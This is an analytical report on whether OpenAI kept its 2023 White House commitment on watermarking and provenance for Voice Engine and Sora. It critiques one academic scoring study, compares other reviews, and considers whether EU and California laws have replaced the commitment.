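Outside reviewers have mostly graded companies as a whole, so their work covers Voice Engine and Sora only indirectly, if at all. In the most complete review, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI all four points for provenance. They based the score on a single post that OpenAI published seven months before it launched Sora, and one of the points looks mistaken.

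### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the White House text, and applied them to 16 companies. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the phrase describes. Press reports, leaks and outside tests did not count. The cut-off was December 31, 2024, about three weeks after Sora's launch.

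Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four authors then resolved the disagreements together. They describe the original 75.6% as substantial agreement, but companies earned just over half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

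OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI missed five points, none of them for provenance. For example, the researchers found no evidence that it had a programme to detect insider threats, and no full account of its flagship model's limitations.

Four indicators cover the fifth commitment: marking audio, marking visual content, providing a tool to recognise the company's own content, and working on shared standards. The average score was 92.2%, the highest for any commitment, but half of the companies had no audio or visual models and got their points automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9%. Apple scored zero, Stability AI missed one point, and OpenAI, Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all got full points, so the score doesn't distinguish between those six.

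For indicators that depended on a particular model, the researchers assessed each company's flagship. Cohere and Palantir automatically received all four provenance points because their flagship models don't generate sound or images. OpenAI's flagship at the time, o1, produces only text, so the same rule would have given OpenAI all four points even if it had never marked any of its output. The researchers departed from this rule for OpenAI and looked for evidence of marking, which was a more demanding test.

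### The evidence for OpenAI's four points

In the longer version of their paper, Wang and colleagues give a reason and a source for every score. For all four of OpenAI's provenance points, the source is the company's post of May 7, 2024.

The researchers credit OpenAI with having "implemented tamper-resistant watermarking on their generated audiovisual content". OpenAI had said only that tamper-resistant watermarking was among the methods it was developing, and the only product it named as having an audio watermark was Voice Engine, then in a limited preview.

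The study's criterion requires the marked audio to come from a publicly available model. The custom voices did not come from one, and OpenAI doesn't mention marking the preset voices in the post, so the cited evidence doesn't support awarding this point. Without it, OpenAI would have had 24 points, the same as second-placed Anthropic, which got its provenance points automatically.

The researchers give the same reason for visual content, and it is wrong there too. In May 2024, OpenAI had not announced an invisible watermark for images or video, and it did not adopt one for images until 2026. OpenAI still deserved the point because it was already attaching C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 images, and the criterion accepts provenance records.

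OpenAI also promised in the post to add C2PA metadata to Sora once it launched the model broadly, and it did so in December 2024, before the study's cut-off. The Sora launch post would have been better evidence than the post the researchers cited, because a promise alone would not have earned the point. Apple received no point for saying that it intended to label AI images in their metadata.

**Detection tool.** The judgement on this point is based on OpenAI's detector for DALL-E 3 images, which did well in the company's internal tests. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation had little effect on it, though OpenAI said other modifications could reduce its performance. The detector could not check Voice Engine clips or Sora videos, and only selected testers could use it.

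The criterion requires only that a company develop a tool to verify its own content, so the point was justified. It was also easy to earn, since Stability AI got it by building Content Credentials into its API. By that standard, Sora's C2PA metadata would also have counted.

**Shared standards.** OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee on the day of the post, which clearly meets the criterion.

OpenAI's full marks therefore show that by the end of 2024 it had publicly described measures of roughly the right kind. They don't show whether those measures worked, covered every product or reached the people who saw the content. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps, so OpenAI would not have lost a point for letting Pro subscribers download Sora videos without the visible watermark.

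The researchers published enough detail for others to check their scores. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be sufficient and require companies to report their progress, for example after six months.

### Other reviews

Two reviews by journalists marked the first anniversary of the commitments in July 2024, when Voice Engine was in preview and Sora was not yet public. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her article found evidence of progress on technical measures such as watermarking, and less on information sharing and public reporting. They point out that such reviews relied on brief answers from the companies, so hers can't confirm that OpenAI's provenance marks worked.

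Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* doesn't discuss provenance, but its main criticism applies to provenance too. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often with weak implementation. His example was bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. He said the wording was so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with a company's models would arguably comply. The fifth commitment is similarly vague because it doesn't define "robust".

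Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI both points for bounties, citing the company's own 2023 announcement. This is another sign that they gave generous scores to companies that described their efforts well.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) later graded OpenAI lower. Eight experts reviewed evidence on eight AI companies, collected up to November 8, 2025. OpenAI came second overall with a C+, but got a C- for "current harms", the category that includes watermarking. That category has seven indicators, including safety benchmarks and user privacy, and each expert could weight them differently, so the C- isn't a grade for watermarking alone. None of the index's suggestions for how OpenAI could improve mentions watermarking.

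The index's evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), is more useful. Its entry for OpenAI's images reads "No watermarking (C2PA metadata)", while Google gets a "Yes" for SynthID. The OpenAI entry contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that OpenAI had watermarked its audiovisual content, even though the sheet's entry on text draws on the same May 2024 post they used. The institute was right about images, which OpenAI did not watermark until 2026.

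### Each clause against each release

No reviewer has published a comparison of the two releases with the text of the commitment. The table below provides one, based on what OpenAI disclosed around the time of each release.

| Clause | Voice Engine preview, March 2024 | Sora launch, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers publicly available systems within scope | Custom voices were not public | Public, and in scope if the comparison is with other video models |
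| Robust provenance, watermarking or both | Audio watermark, with no published error rates | C2PA metadata, plus a visible watermark that Pro subscribers could leave out |
| Tools or APIs to recognise the system's content | No public detector | Internal search tool; anyone with C2PA software could check an original file |
| Identifier of the service or model | Not disclosed | C2PA metadata identified Sora |
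| Work with industry and standards bodies | OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024 | Used C2PA's standard |
| Users can understand that content is AI-generated | Depended on partners telling listeners | Yes, where the visible watermark remained |

### The case that OpenAI complied

The defence of Voice Engine is that the commitment covered neither a private preview nor ChatGPT's preset voices. OpenAI watermarked the custom voices anyway, so it did more than it had promised.

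The defence of Sora relies mainly on the words "or both", which would make C2PA metadata on every video enough to meet the commitment. On this view, the visible watermark was optional, so OpenAI could let Pro subscribers remove it.

The White House text also gives provenance systems as an example of "robust mechanisms", which suggests that its drafters considered signed records robust enough. Signed records are robust in one respect, because a forger can't easily produce OpenAI's signature.

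The fifth commitment doesn't require a public detection tool. The sixth, by contrast, obliges companies to "publicly report" what their models can and can't do, so the drafters evidently would have asked for openness in the fifth if they had wanted it. OpenAI's internal search tool would therefore meet the clause on tools, and the free C2PA software that could read the record in an original Sora file arguably would too.

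### The case that it fell short

The commitment begins with a promise to deploy mechanisms that "enable users to understand" whether content is AI-generated. In the document's introduction, the White House describes the companies' duty as "making it easy for users to tell". If these phrases govern the clauses that follow, a tool that only OpenAI's investigators can use does little to keep the promise. The tool did not help people who saw a Pro subscriber's video after its metadata had been removed.

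It is also hard to call a mark robust if an ordinary upload removes it. In May 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that people could remove C2PA metadata and said that platforms and others who handle content would need to help retain it. Seven months later, it released Sora with an option that left metadata as the only mark on the file.

OpenAI was also slow to give the public a way to check content. Its first public verification tool, for images, appeared in May 2026, 34 months after the commitment and weeks after Sora's website and app closed. OpenAI added support for audio that July, 28 months after the Voice Engine preview.

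The risk of helping attackers is a fair reason to limit access to a detector, but OpenAI could still have published the error rates of Sora's search tool or let outside researchers apply to test it, as it had already done with its image detector.

The disagreement over Sora is largely about what a mark has to be robust against. C2PA metadata resists forgery but often doesn't survive an upload. Surviving an upload seems the better test, because the commitment opens with a promise to help users understand whether content is AI-generated, and most people see a video only after someone has uploaded it. Sora videos with a visible watermark did reasonably well by that test, but Pro downloads without one did badly. OpenAI can defend its compliance with individual clauses, but it has no good argument that those downloads meet the opening promise.

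The case against Voice Engine is much weaker, because the commitment probably didn't apply to the preview in the first place.

### Have newer laws replaced the commitment?

The companies intended their commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The European Union now has such a regulation, the AI Act. According to a summary by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the Act requires synthetic text, images, video and audio to carry machine-readable marks so that they can be detected as AI-generated.

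The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so it now applies to both old and new systems. The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

These rules largely did not affect Sora. Because it was on the market before August, it had extra time to comply, and OpenAI had scheduled the API, its last remaining part, to close on September 24, before that time ran out. The rules also don't cover Sora videos that were already circulating before August 2. The law firm Cobalt explains that companies do not have to mark such content, although the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible.

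The duty covers the synthetic speech that OpenAI now offers in the EU. OpenAI announced SynthID for audio on July 31, 2026, two days before the duty took effect. It didn't give the law as a reason, but the timing suggests it may have been one. In October, OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU and said it was doing so to comply with the AI Act.

California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to the commitment by requiring large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate. Providers must also offer the public a free tool for checking whether such content came from their systems, a requirement the White House text did not clearly include. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2024, and the legislature later postponed its start to August 2, 2026.

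Whether either law ends the commitment depends on whose regulations count. "Regulations" most naturally means national rules in the United States, because the White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations and promised to pursue legislation "at home", while working with allies on a separate international code of conduct. On that reading, a state or European law would not replace a promise made to the whole country. The argument for counting the two laws is that the text doesn't say "federal" or "American", and both laws deal with marking AI-generated sound and pictures.

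OpenAI introduced text marking in the EU because European law required it, which gave users in the United States nothing. The fifth commitment doesn't cover text, but if a foreign law were enough to release OpenAI from its promise, the company could likewise mark audio or video only where the law requires it. The commitment is therefore better read as still standing, although it remains as unenforceable as it was in 2023.
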